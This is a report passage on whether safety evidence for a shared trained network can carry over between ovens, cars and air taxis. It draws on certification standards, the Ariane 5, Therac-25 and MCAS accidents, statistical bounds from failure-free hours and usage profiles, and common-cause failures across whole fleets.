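Railways come closest to what the supplier wants. European signalling standards distinguish a *generic product*, such as a computer usable in many signalling systems; a *generic application*, such as a standard way of using that computer to control level crossings; and a *specific application*, such as the crossing on a particular road. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2018) defines "cross-acceptance" as the status of a product that one authority has accepted and others can accept without further assessment. Cross-acceptance is meant for generic products and generic applications, not for specific applications. The new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), still covers both generic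 systems and specific applications.

Under the *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* from Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, an applicant can refer to a generic safety case to avoid repeating work, but only a safety case for the specific application can support permission to put the system into service. At a level crossing, engineers can rely on earlier work that shows the computer detects its own faults, but they still have to show that the barriers come down early enough for the trains on that line.

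### Moving a computer from trains to aircraft

Companies have much less guidance on reuse between industries. In *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains*, Ruiz, Juez Uriagereka and colleagues (2017) found no guidance on assessing a product certified in one industry against another industry's standards. They developed a method for this and tried it with practitioners on a real case, which is the closest precedent for moving a program from ovens to air taxis.

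*An Industrial Experience in Cross Domain Assurance Projects* (Ruiz, Larrucea and colleagues, 2015) describes how Thales, a French company that made both railway and aircraft electronics, wanted to use a railway computer and its operating system in aircraft. The existing documents followed EN 50128, the railway software standard, but the aviation authorities would expect evidence that met DO-178C, the current aviation software standard. The aim was to build as much of the aviation dossier as possible from the railway documents.

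The researchers broke both standards down into activities and the documents these produce, and entered them into a software tool. They then looked for each item's counterpart in the other standard. About 28% of the items had a full counterpart, 53% had a partial one and 19% had none. The tool could carry over the railway evidence when the match was full, but engineers otherwise had to list the extra work needed to meet the aviation objective.

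Some of the gaps are smaller than they look, because the two industries put the same duty in different documents. For example, EN 50128 has a section on deploying and maintaining software. DO-178C has no equivalent, but the rules for the aircraft as a whole cover its continued airworthiness. Other gaps would take real work to close. Aviation attaches great importance to the conditions for moving from one stage of development to the next, and a team that did not record these at the time may find them hard to reconstruct. The percentages also count every item equally, though one missing item might take an afternoon to write and another might require months of testing.

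Ruiz and colleagues estimate that reuse saved about 27% of the effort, and 54% with their method. These figures cover assurance work, such as interpreting the standards, tracing which requirements the old evidence meets and preparing the new documents. They do not measure how safe the computer was. The 54% cannot be the saving on the whole certification effort, because the researchers say their method could improve only 41.5% of that effort. If the 54% applies to this part, the overall saving is about 23%. The people who developed the method made the estimate with two Thales employees, and they do not report that an aviation authority approved the result.

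Even so, the study makes a good case that companies can reuse a substantial amount of evidence between industries in favourable cases. Ruiz and colleagues set three conditions for reuse: the development process must be acceptable in the new industry, the design details must be available, and the intended function must carry over. The Thales computer easily met the last condition, because an operating system starts programs, divides up memory and passes messages in an aircraft just as it does in a train. Its software was also conventional, so engineers could read the code and trace each requirement to it.

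The shared program does not meet the last condition, because choosing an oven's temperature and choosing the thrust of an air taxi's rotors are different functions. The design details are also a problem, because a supplier could hand over every weight in the network and the air taxi company would still know little about how the network behaves. The chip and the conventional code that multiplies the inputs by the weights are the parts most like the Thales computer. Multiplication is the same in a car and an air taxi, so if both used the same chip, a supplier could plausibly reuse much of the evidence about the chip and this code, which might save a similar share of the effort.

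### A common process for every industry

If every industry followed the same procedure, nobody would need to map one standard onto another. The *Booklet on certification topic analysis* (2014) compares the separate standards for rail, road and air to a Tower of Babel and calls for an approach that covers them all. Papadopoulos and McDermid had already examined this possibility for transport in 1999. According to Ruiz and colleagues, the pair compared standards on five points: the development and safety processes, how engineers set safety requirements, how they assign integrity levels, which techniques they must use for components, and what goes into the safety case.

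Zeller and colleagues, who worked at Siemens, extended the idea beyond transport to medical devices, nuclear power and industrial automation. They outlined a process with eight steps:

| Step | Is it the same in every industry? |
|---|---|
| Find the hazards and assess their risks | Yes |
| Set safety requirements and integrity levels | Yes, but industries draw the line of acceptable risk in different places |
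| Assign levels to the parts of the system | No |
| Divide a level between several parts | Only some industries allow it, under different rules |
| Write a safety concept, which explains how the parts will meet the requirements | Yes, though its contents differ |
| Verify and validate the software | No |
| Compile the safety case | Yes |
| Assess separately whether the work conforms to the standard | Only in aerospace and railways |

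Standards derived from the same parent standard are the most similar. *Towards a Safety-oriented Process Line for Enabling Reuse in Safety Critical Systems*, by Gallina, Sljivo and Jaradat, compares the car standard with a railway standard, both of which derive from IEC 61508. Engineers in both industries identify hazards, classify them and record the results, and both standards suggest techniques such as brainstorming, checklists and checking how each part could fail. Aviation's software standard does not derive from IEC 61508, but *A Comparative Analysis of Aviation and Ground Vehicle Software Development Standards* (Crots and Skentzos, 2024) argues that the basic methods of the aviation and car standards would suit any transport system.

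With a common process, a company that makes several kinds of machine could train its engineers once, buy one set of analysis tools and use one layout for its safety cases. But it would still have to analyse each machine separately, because the same steps lead to different results. A team that looks for hazards in an oven will find the plastic tray, and the same team using the same checklist on an air taxi will find the wrong value for the aircraft's tilt.

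The proposal also has gaps in the areas most important to the shared program. Zeller and colleagues did not include household appliances, and they left trials in different industries for later. They list verification as specific to each industry, and it is also the hardest step for a trained network.

### Approved tools

Tools are easier to move between industries than the products they help to make. Some tools, such as a program that turns a diagram into code, produce software, and others check it. A tool's mistake may make the finished machine dangerous, so safety standards require engineers to *qualify* any tool that could do harm, which means showing that it works well enough for its purpose.

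In *Enabling Cross-domain Reuse of Tool Qualification Certification Artefacts*, Gallina, Kashiyarandi and colleagues studied this question for a tool that checks communication networks. They note that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, already allows a tool developed under DO-330, aviation's standard for tools, to be considered suitable even for ASIL D projects. They found that only one task, writing the source code, was exactly the same in DO-330 and IEC 61508. But most of the other tasks partly overlapped, so they expect a company that has qualified a tool under IEC 61508 to reuse much of that work for aviation.

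One proposal divides the argument for a tool into three parts. A company moving to a new standard can reuse the part about tasks that are identical in the old and new standards, adapt the part about similar tasks, and write the part about tasks unique to the new standard from scratch. The last part is expected to take most of the new effort. The proposal is an outline and includes no measurement of how much work it would save.

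The qualification a tool needs also depends on how people use it. ZVEI gives the example of a program that generates code. If nobody tests the code systematically, an error could go unnoticed, so the tool needs the most demanding qualification. If engineers fully test and review the code, they will probably catch the error, and the same tool needs no qualification. A carmaker that skipped qualification because it tested everything could not simply pass its paperwork to a company that tests less.

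### Which evidence about a learned component carries over?

These schemes and studies cover conventional software and hardware, not trained networks, but they suggest what a supplier could reuse if it moved a program from ovens or cars to air taxis.

The *training tools* are promising candidates for reuse. A program that counts a network's errors is a checking tool, and evidence that it counts correctly in pictures of food should mostly hold for pictures of landing pads. It would need new tests if the air taxi company wanted it to measure something else, such as the distance in metres between the pad's predicted and actual centres. The software that adjusts the weights is harder to qualify because its output becomes part of the product. A reviewer may spot a code generator's mistake by reading the code, but a mistake in the weights will probably show up only in tests of the finished network.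 The oven maker's tests may be too lenient for an aircraft.

*Data records* can be reused in another industry as facts about the supplier's data. If a supplier has estimated that 0.5% of its two million kitchen photographs have the wrong label, an air taxi company can use that figure to judge how careful the supplier is. But the photographs don't help the company show that the data cover the conditions in which its aircraft will fly.

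Sharing a program also creates a data problem that separate programs would largely avoid. If the car team adds a large collection of aerial photographs to the common training data, and the air taxi team has reserved some of the same photographs for its tests, the test results will look better than they should. The supplier would need a single register covering every industry's test pictures.

*Test methods* can move between industries almost unchanged because the same statistics apply. If a network makes no errors on *n* independent pictures, engineers can be 95% confident that its true error rate under those conditions is below about 3/*n*. The number of pictures needed depends on the error rate each company has to show. An oven maker that wants to show a rate below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 pictures without an error, while an air taxi company that has to show a rate below one in a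 million needs about three million. The two companies also need different pictures and different definitions of an error. For example, a two-second delay in identifying a landing pad may count as an error, even though the same delay is acceptable for a dish in an oven.

The model itself fits the existing schemes badly. The supplier can prove that the oven and the air taxi contain the same file by comparing checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents. That satisfies the FAA's condition that the component has not changed. But they use the program differently and probably have different hardware.

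Functions that one machine doesn't need are another obstacle. According to ZVEI, aviation projects have to remove such code, while carmakers can keep it if they ensure it stays inactive, for instance by monitoring which functions the program calls. An engineer installing the program in an air taxi could leave out the small output layer that sets an oven's temperature. But what the network had learned from kitchens would remain in weights that it also uses for landing pads, so the engineer could not simply remove that knowledge or switch it off.

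A supplier would have a better chance with a narrower component. Suppose it sold a network that only reports people within 30 metres, in daylight, from a camera about a metre above the ground. It could state these conditions as assumptions, as the supplier of a safety element out of context does. The makers of a small delivery vehicle and a pavement robot could then check whether their machines met them. The network's intended function would be the same in both machines, though each maker would have to decide what its machine should do when the network reported a person or missed one. The maker of an air taxi could see at once that the assumptions did not hold, because its camera would view people from above.

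*Measured performance* is the hardest evidence to reuse because it depends on the network, the hardware and the surroundings together. If the person detector missed two people in 10,000 tests on the delivery vehicle, the maker of the pavement robot could reasonably expect a similar rate on the same streets with the same camera and chip. It might ask for partial credit and run a smaller set of tests to confirm the rate. The air taxi company should not ask for any credit, but it could use the figure to plan its own tests. A company could use a long service record from another machine in the same way. In neither case could the company report the old error rate as that of the new aircraft.

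## Does a good record in one machine show safety in another?

Engineers use the term *proven in use* for the argument that a component is safe enough to use again because it has served for a long time without dangerous failures. An oven maker could make this argument to an air taxi company if the shared program had run in kitchens for billions of hours without a dangerous failure, since the air taxi would contain the same weights. The argument is often sound when the new use closely resembles the old one, but several well-documented accidents happened after engineers moved software, or a design, from a machine in which it had worked well to one that differed in some important way.

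### Ariane 5: a limit that Ariane 4 never reached

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up 39 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. It steered using an inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it worked well.

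The failure began in a routine that aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers let the routine run about 40 seconds into the flight. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could then restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it to keep the software consistent with earlier rockets. The board presumed that they did not want to change software that worked.

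The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number was too large to convert.

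The backup unit, which ran identical software, shut down first, and the active unit followed about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The number alone would not necessarily have destroyed the rocket, but the specification required the processor to stop after any software error. The designers chose this rule because they had mainly thought about random hardware faults, which switching to a backup handles well. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. When engineers simulated the whole flight, they replaced the real units with a software model, partly because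 they considered the units already fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the problem.

The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check the range of every variable. Engineers can finish this work for conventional code, although it takes a long time. A network trained in ovens may also depend on assumptions, such as the camera always pointing down at a dish under a yellow lamp. No line of code contains such an assumption, so engineers can discover it only by testing the network in conditions where the assumption is false.

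### Therac-25: software that had relied on hardware

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* that its programmers reused routines from two older machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. In those machines, the computer only added convenience. The hardware could work without it and had interlocks, devices that keep the beam off when the machine is set up wrongly. AECL left out many of these interlocks on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

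The machine could treat patients with X-rays or with electrons, and the X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong. Operators often typed "x" when they meant "e" and then went back to correct it. After the operator entered the prescription, the program took about eight seconds to set the magnets, but it checked for corrections during only part of that time. If the operator corrected the entry quickly enough, the screen showed the right treatment while the machine kept some settings for the wrong one.

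In March 1986, a man in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. The same error killed another patient at the clinic within weeks.

The Therac-20 contained the same bug as the Therac-25 but had injured nobody. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when new students started using it, then worked normally for months. After the Texas accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The bug was only a nuisance there because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

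The assumption that something else would stop the beam if the software made a mistake no longer held in the Therac-25. The Therac-20's good record depended on both its software and its interlocks, but AECL carried over only the software. The same could happen with the shared program. If an oven maker counts only fires, its record will leave out every mistake that the thermal cut-out corrected. To learn how often the program errs, the maker would have to log each time the cut-out acts, just as Borger had to look into the fuses. But Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have, so it may be unclear which part produced the good record.

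Even the Therac-25's own record was misleading. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. In that time the operator had learned to type faster, so the dangerous situation became more likely as the record grew. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

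Many other things contributed to the accidents. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave, without justification, a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy. The machine displayed only "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. In the March accident, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. AECL's engineers told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that software is safer because people have used it a lot, and suggest that rewriting it from scratch may often be safer than reusing it.

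### MCAS: from a military tanker to an airliner

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed down the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It reacted to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, and it forced both aircraft into dives. The crashes killed 346 people.

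Boeing had earlier put a system of the same name in the KC-46, a military tanker based on the 767. The House Transportation Committee of the US Congress compared the two versions:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One |
| Movements of the stabilizer | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement at a time |
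| How the pilots could stop it | Pull back on the controls | Carry out a procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

Boeing moved MCAS into a new setting twice, first from the tanker to the 737 MAX and then from high speeds to lower ones. Boeing first designed the 737 MAX's version to act only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and to move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Bellamy (2019) reports that the software used a table of high-speed values from the tanker, and that engineers added low-speed values to it during flight testing.

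Regulators from several countries who reviewed the certification criticised this reuse. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had reused data, architecture and assumptions from a previous aircraft configuration without examining closely enough whether they suited the new one. The first safety issues the FAA (2022) lists are MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabilizer, and the tanker's version differed on all three.

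Boeing also assumed that pilots would take one second to recognise the problem and three more to respond correctly. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would have moved only about 1.1 degrees by then. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these times, which came from guidance for test pilots who know what failure to expect. CBS News reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The final version of MCAS could move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees in ten seconds.

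Boeing's safety assessment also made an assumption about how people would use the aircraft. The limit for a hazardous failure was one in 10 million. To meet it, Boeing multiplied the probability that MCAS would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope (its range of speeds and manoeuvres), which it put at one in 1,000. The reviewers said this was not the industry's standard approach. Multiplying the two meant MCAS could be 1,000 times as likely to fail and still meet the limit.

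MCAS is a weaker example of reused software than Ariane 5 or the Therac-25, because Boeing changed so much. The House Transportation Committee calls the two versions fundamentally different. Oversight also failed. Boeing did not update some of the certification documents after the redesign, the FAA handed approval of important safety documents back to the company, and the pilots' manual did not describe the system. But a supplier may move a shared program between machines in the same way, changing it at every step and keeping a familiar name that makes it seem less new than it is.

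Three accidents can't show how often reuse fails, because nobody holds an inquiry when reused software works. They do show the need to ask which situations a record covers and what else was protecting people at the time.

### How many hours without a failure are enough?

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and its hours of use are independent. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*n*). To find the 95% upper bound, an engineer asks which failure rate would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

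e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 ÷ *n*

The rule that gives engineers 3/*n* for pictures also applies to hours. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft, they need three billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one machine would take about 342,000 years and a thousand machines about 342. If a single failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

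In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish such low failure rates for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as good as human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

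The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses this arithmetic in its rules for proven-in-use arguments. For a function at ASIL D, a component needs about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident. The figure is lower than three billion because the standard requires 70% confidence instead of 95%. The carmaker also has to analyse any change to the component or its operating conditions.

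Household appliances could easily supply these hours. If 300 million ovens each run for an hour a day, they accumulate three billion hours in ten days. A thousand air taxis that each fly 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years. This makes the ovens' record tempting to use as evidence for air taxis, which can't accumulate enough hours themselves.

Even for ovens, three billion hours may be weaker evidence than they seem. The manufacturer has to hear about the failures. If owners report only one dangerous failure in ten, a record with no reports supports a bound of one failure in 100 million hours, not one in a billion. The hours also have to represent normal use. Ten days in December would include many roasts but few of the dishes people cook in July. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers must rule out effects that build up over time, such as data accumulating in memory, and must consider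 software updates. When the manufacturer sends out new weights, it has to start counting again unless it can show that the change doesn't matter.

### What earlier knowledge can add

Nobody certifies an aircraft on failure-free hours alone. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about 50–50 if nothing else is known. Engineers usually know more, because they have examined the design and checked the code. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this knowledge with the test results.

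Suppose engineers have examined a program and are 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults at all. They don't claim to know how often it would fail if they were wrong, so they assume whatever failure rate would make the prediction worst. If *p* is their initial confidence, the probability that the program survives another *m* hours, after *n* hours without a failure, is at least the lowest value that this expression takes for any λ:

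(*p* + (1 − *p*) e^(−λ(*n* + *m*))) ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) e^(−λ*n*))

The worst case is a λ between the extremes, because a program with a very high λ would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very low λ would probably survive the next *m* hours too. With *p* at 95%, the minimum probability of running without a failure is about 98.7% for another *n* hours and 96.4% for another 10*n*. Without the initial confidence, the reasoning behind the 50–50 rule gives only about 9% for another 10*n*. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that engineers with such confidence can expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as they have already seen.

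Most of this benefit comes from the engineers' confidence before testing, so the result is justified only if that confidence was. They already thought that the program had at least a 95% chance of never failing, and testing raised the chance of no failure in the next 10*n* hours by only 1.4 percentage points.

A company can use this reasoning to introduce a machine gradually, which is called *bootstrapping*. In the first year, it operates only a few machines and needs confidence in perhaps 100,000 hours of operation, for which 10,000 hours of testing may be enough. If the year passes without a failure, those 100,000 hours support a larger fleet the next year. Early passengers take a greater risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised bootstrapping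 that rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when engineers have good reasons for confidence beforehand.

The method is of little use for a trained network on its own. Nobody can be 95% confident that a network has no faults if it misread 50 of 10,000 test pictures, and engineers can't yet gain that confidence by studying its inner workings. The confidence would also have to apply to the new machine. An engineer might reasonably be 95% sure that the program has no dangerous faults in an oven but have no idea whether it has any in an air taxi.

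### From one usage profile to another

A machine's failure rate is an average over the situations in which people use it. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate for robots and self-driving cars as the sum, over all situations, of each situation's probability multiplied by the chance of failure in it. The list of situations with their frequencies is the machine's *usage profile*. Engineers can use this definition to work out how much a record in one machine shows about another.

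Let *p*(*s*) be the share of the old machine's use that consists of situation *s*, and let *q*(*s*) be its share in the new machine. Let *f*(*s*) be the chance that the program fails in that situation. The overall failure probabilities are

*F*(old) = Σ *p*(*s*) *f*(*s*) and *F*(new) = Σ *q*(*s*) *f*(*s*)

Now suppose that no situation is more than *K* times as frequent in the new machine as in the old one, so *q*(*s*) is never greater than *K* × *p*(*s*). Replacing each *q*(*s*) with this larger value gives

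*F*(new) ≤ Σ *K* *p*(*s*) *f*(*s*) = *K* × *F*(old)

The new machine's failure probability is therefore at most *K* times the old machine's. If the old machine ran for *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the new machine's failure probability is 3*K*/*n* per hour.

For example, suppose a company has run small delivery vehicles in one city for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, and wants to use the same vehicles in a snowier one:

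| Situation | Share of hours, first city | Share of hours, second city | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 70% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Night or rain | 29% | 40% | 1.4 |
| Snow | 1% | 10% | 10 |

The upper bound for the first city is one failure in 10 million hours. Snow is ten times as common in the second city, so *K* is 10 and the bound there is one failure in a million hours. Of the 30 million hours in the first city, 300,000 were in snow, and those hours show only that the vehicle fails less than once in 100,000 hours of snow. The second city has snow a tenth of the time, so failures in snow could occur there as often as once in a million hours overall.

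If the first city had no snow at all, *K* would be 10% divided by zero, which is infinite. The vehicle might fail every time it snowed, and the record would look exactly the same. Engineers can deal with this by separating the new situations from the familiar ones. If new situations make up a share ε of the new use, and *K* covers all the others, then

*F*(new) ≤ *K* × *F*(old) + ε

To use this formula for a limit of one in a billion, the company would have to show that new situations take up less than a billionth of the vehicle's time, or provide separate evidence about how the program handles them.

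The calculation also requires *f*(*s*) to be the same in both machines, which means the program must behave the same way in the same situation, with the same consequences. A different camera, a slower chip or a missing interlock can break this condition. So can a different definition of failure. If the program fails to detect the food for two seconds, the oven keeps cooking and nobody notices. Three billion hours without a recorded failure could include millions of such gaps, and a similar gap above a landing pad could kill an aircraft's passengers.

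Engineers also have to decide what counts as one situation. If "snow" includes a light flurry in the first city and a blizzard in the second, the program may fail more often in the second city's snow, and the bound would then no longer hold. Listing blizzards separately makes the comparison fairer, but the first city may have had almost none, so *K* becomes enormous. Narrower categories make the assumption of equal behaviour more plausible but leave less data in each, and no choice of categories avoids this problem for two very different machines.

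The accidents fit this calculation quite well. Ariane 4 never reached Ariane 5's horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds of flight, so *K* was infinite. Students had already made quick corrections on the Therac-20, but *f*(*s*) changed on the Therac-25, because the same software mistake now injured a patient instead of blowing a fuse. Boeing changed both with MCAS. It extended the system to low speeds, and because the system used only one sensor and could repeat its commands, a false reading could do much more harm than on the tanker.

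### Three billion oven hours and ten thousand flight hours

Suppose the shared program has run in ovens for three billion hours without a dangerous failure, and the air taxi company has made 10,000 hours of test flights without one. A salesperson might add these to get 3,000,010,000 hours, which would give an upper bound of about one failure in a billion hours, the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition.

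The bound would be valid if *K* were 1. If some situations were a thousand times as frequent in the air taxi as in the ovens, it would rise to one in a million. But an oven never approaches a landing pad or encounters a gust of wind or a person running across the ground below, so *K* is infinite. Almost the whole flight consists of new situations, so ε is close to 1, and the oven record gives no useful upper bound on the failure rate in flight. The company can rely only on its own 10,000 hours, which support a bound of 3 in 10,000 (about one failure in 3,300 hours), or 300,000 times the limit.

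A program with a spotless combined record across cars, aircraft and household appliances could still be very dangerous in aircraft. If it caused a crash once in every 20,000 flight hours on average, it would have a 61% chance of completing 10,000 hours of test flights without one. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand air taxis, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would have about 100 crashes a year.

The hours logged in ovens are still useful evidence about the chip, if both machines use the same one at similar temperatures. Three billion hours could show a lot about how often its memory corrupts a weight. Engineers would have to check how vibration and altitude affect the chip, but they can measure those effects.

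### Does broad training change the answer?

Supporters of a shared program can reasonably reply that the calculation treats every new situation as one in which the program might always fail, although people train general models to handle new situations. Google's robot found the picture of Taylor Swift although she was not in its robot data. An air taxi may encounter a child running towards it only once in many thousands of flights, but cars encounter running children every day. A program that has learned from cars might therefore recognise the child when a program trained only on flights would not.

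This could well be true, and it would be a strong reason to prefer the shared program. Mathematically, it is a claim that *f*(*s*) is low in situations the old record doesn't cover. The record can't show this, so the claim needs separate evidence. In robot experiments, training on one kind of machine has sometimes improved performance on another and sometimes reduced it. He and colleagues point out that dangerous events are so rare that most data contain little information about them. Adding a billion hours of ordinary cooking to the training data would add little information about dangerous events.

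A fair experiment would compare two programs of the same size. Engineers would train a specialist only on flight data, and the shared program on the same flight data plus recordings from cars and ovens. A separate team would choose rare flight situations in advance and keep them out of both sets of training data. If the specialist failed in 40 of 1,000 trials of those situations and the shared program in 10, broad training would have cut failures by three quarters.

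The shared program failed in one of every 100 trials in the experiment, which would not yet be enough for a safety claim. Suppose an air taxi meets a flock of birds once in 10,000 flight hours, and that mishandling the flock is fatal. To keep crashes from this cause below one in a billion flight hours, the program must fail in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters. Engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show this.

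Encountering 300,000 real flocks would take three billion flight hours, so nearly all the trials would have to be simulated. Simulation can underestimate risk when it differs from the real world, according to He and colleagues. Durand and colleagues would require flight tests to validate any simulator. They would also include rare cases in the test data and weight them by how often they occur in operation. A thousand pictures of birds should therefore count less in the final failure rate than a thousand pictures of ordinary landings, even though the birds may be the more important test.

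The company would also have to estimate how often its aircraft will meet something that isn't on its list. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the company classifies each of its 10,000 flight hours by the most unusual event in it, and 20 kinds of event appear only once, the chance that the next hour will bring a new kind is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Most surprises are harmless, but the company can't assume this without showing how the program responds to events it has never seen.

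A supplier could also collect evidence on how well it predicts the program's safety in new kinds of machine. Before each move, it would publish an upper limit for the failure rate in the new machine, then test the machine enough to find out whether the limit was right. Each move would count as one trial, however many hours the machines had run. If 20 such predictions all proved correct, the supplier could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of similar predictions would be wrong. This would be good evidence that the supplier understands how its program behaves in new machines, and might justify fewer flight tests. But the chance of a wrong prediction could still be as high as about one in seven, which is far too high to replace those tests, and very few companies make 20 kinds of machine.

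## Could one shared program make many machines fail at once?

If ovens, cars and air taxis run identical weights, and one company updates them all, a single mistake could reach every machine on the same day. A failure rate doesn't capture this risk, because it gives the average number of failures over a period but not whether they happen one at a time or all together.

### Common-cause failure

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as failures of multiple components that share root causes. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, adds that the failures must happen close enough together to put the system's task in doubt. According to Zio (2025), modern systems have plenty of backups but still fail because one cause can defeat several of them, and ignoring this leads engineers to grossly underestimate the risk.

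Engineers often calculate the effect with the *beta-factor model*, which splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect only one component. The fraction β covers failures from a shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide to reliability software, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails when that cause occurs.

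Suppose an air taxi has two flight computers, either of which can fly it, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both computers fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. If 5% of failures have a shared cause that disables both computers at once, the chance is about 5% of one in 10,000, or one in 200,000, which is 500 times as high. Engineers call this share β, and IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating it from a system's design and maintenance.

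For a design fault in software, β (the share of failures that affect all copies at once) can be close to 100%. Two copies of a program that receive the same input produce the same error, as Ariane 5's two guidance units did.

### A million machines

If a fleet has a million machines, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any day, one machine fails per day on average. None fails on 37% of days, and more than ten fail on only about one day in 270,000 years.

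Now suppose that the only cause of failure is a trigger that affects every machine at once and has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on any given day. Each owner faces the same risk as before, and the fleet still averages one failure a day. But the whole fleet fails together about once every 2,700 years, and no machine fails in between.

Both fleets have the same average failure rate, so a target for failures per hour can't distinguish them. A fleet's record can also be misleading. In ten years, the fleet with independent failures would have about 3,650, while the fleet with the shared trigger would have a 99.6% chance of having none. The second fleet's manufacturer would probably think it had the safer product.

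The standard deviation, which measures how far the daily number of failures typically is from its average, does distinguish them. It is 1 if all failures are independent, 100 if 1% of them are shared, and 1,000 if all are. Insurers usually reduce swings in their losses by covering many customers, but this works badly when customers share a cause of failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly proves that when a fleet of AI agents runs on one model, the risk from a common shock does not shrink as the fleet grows.

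Simultaneous failures also do more harm than the same number spread over time. Suppose the machines are ovens and one failure in a thousand starts a fire. Independent failures would start a fire about every three years. The shared trigger would start a thousand fires in one day, and fire crews would reach some too late. If the manufacturer had 500 technicians who could each repair eight ovens a day, the last household would wait 250 days for its repair.

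A safe state for one machine may not be safe when a whole fleet enters it at once. A stopped car is usually only a nuisance, but a thousand stopped cars can block the roads that ambulances need. Suppose 200 air taxis have to land immediately in a city with 20 landing pads, each of which can take one aircraft every three minutes. The last would land after half an hour, which may be longer than its battery lasts.

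### How one cause reaches many machines

| Shared cause | Machines at risk | When they fail |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the weights or the base model | All that meet the situation that triggers it | Usually at different times |
| A bad update | All that install it | Often within hours |
| Loss of a cloud service | All that depend on it | At once |
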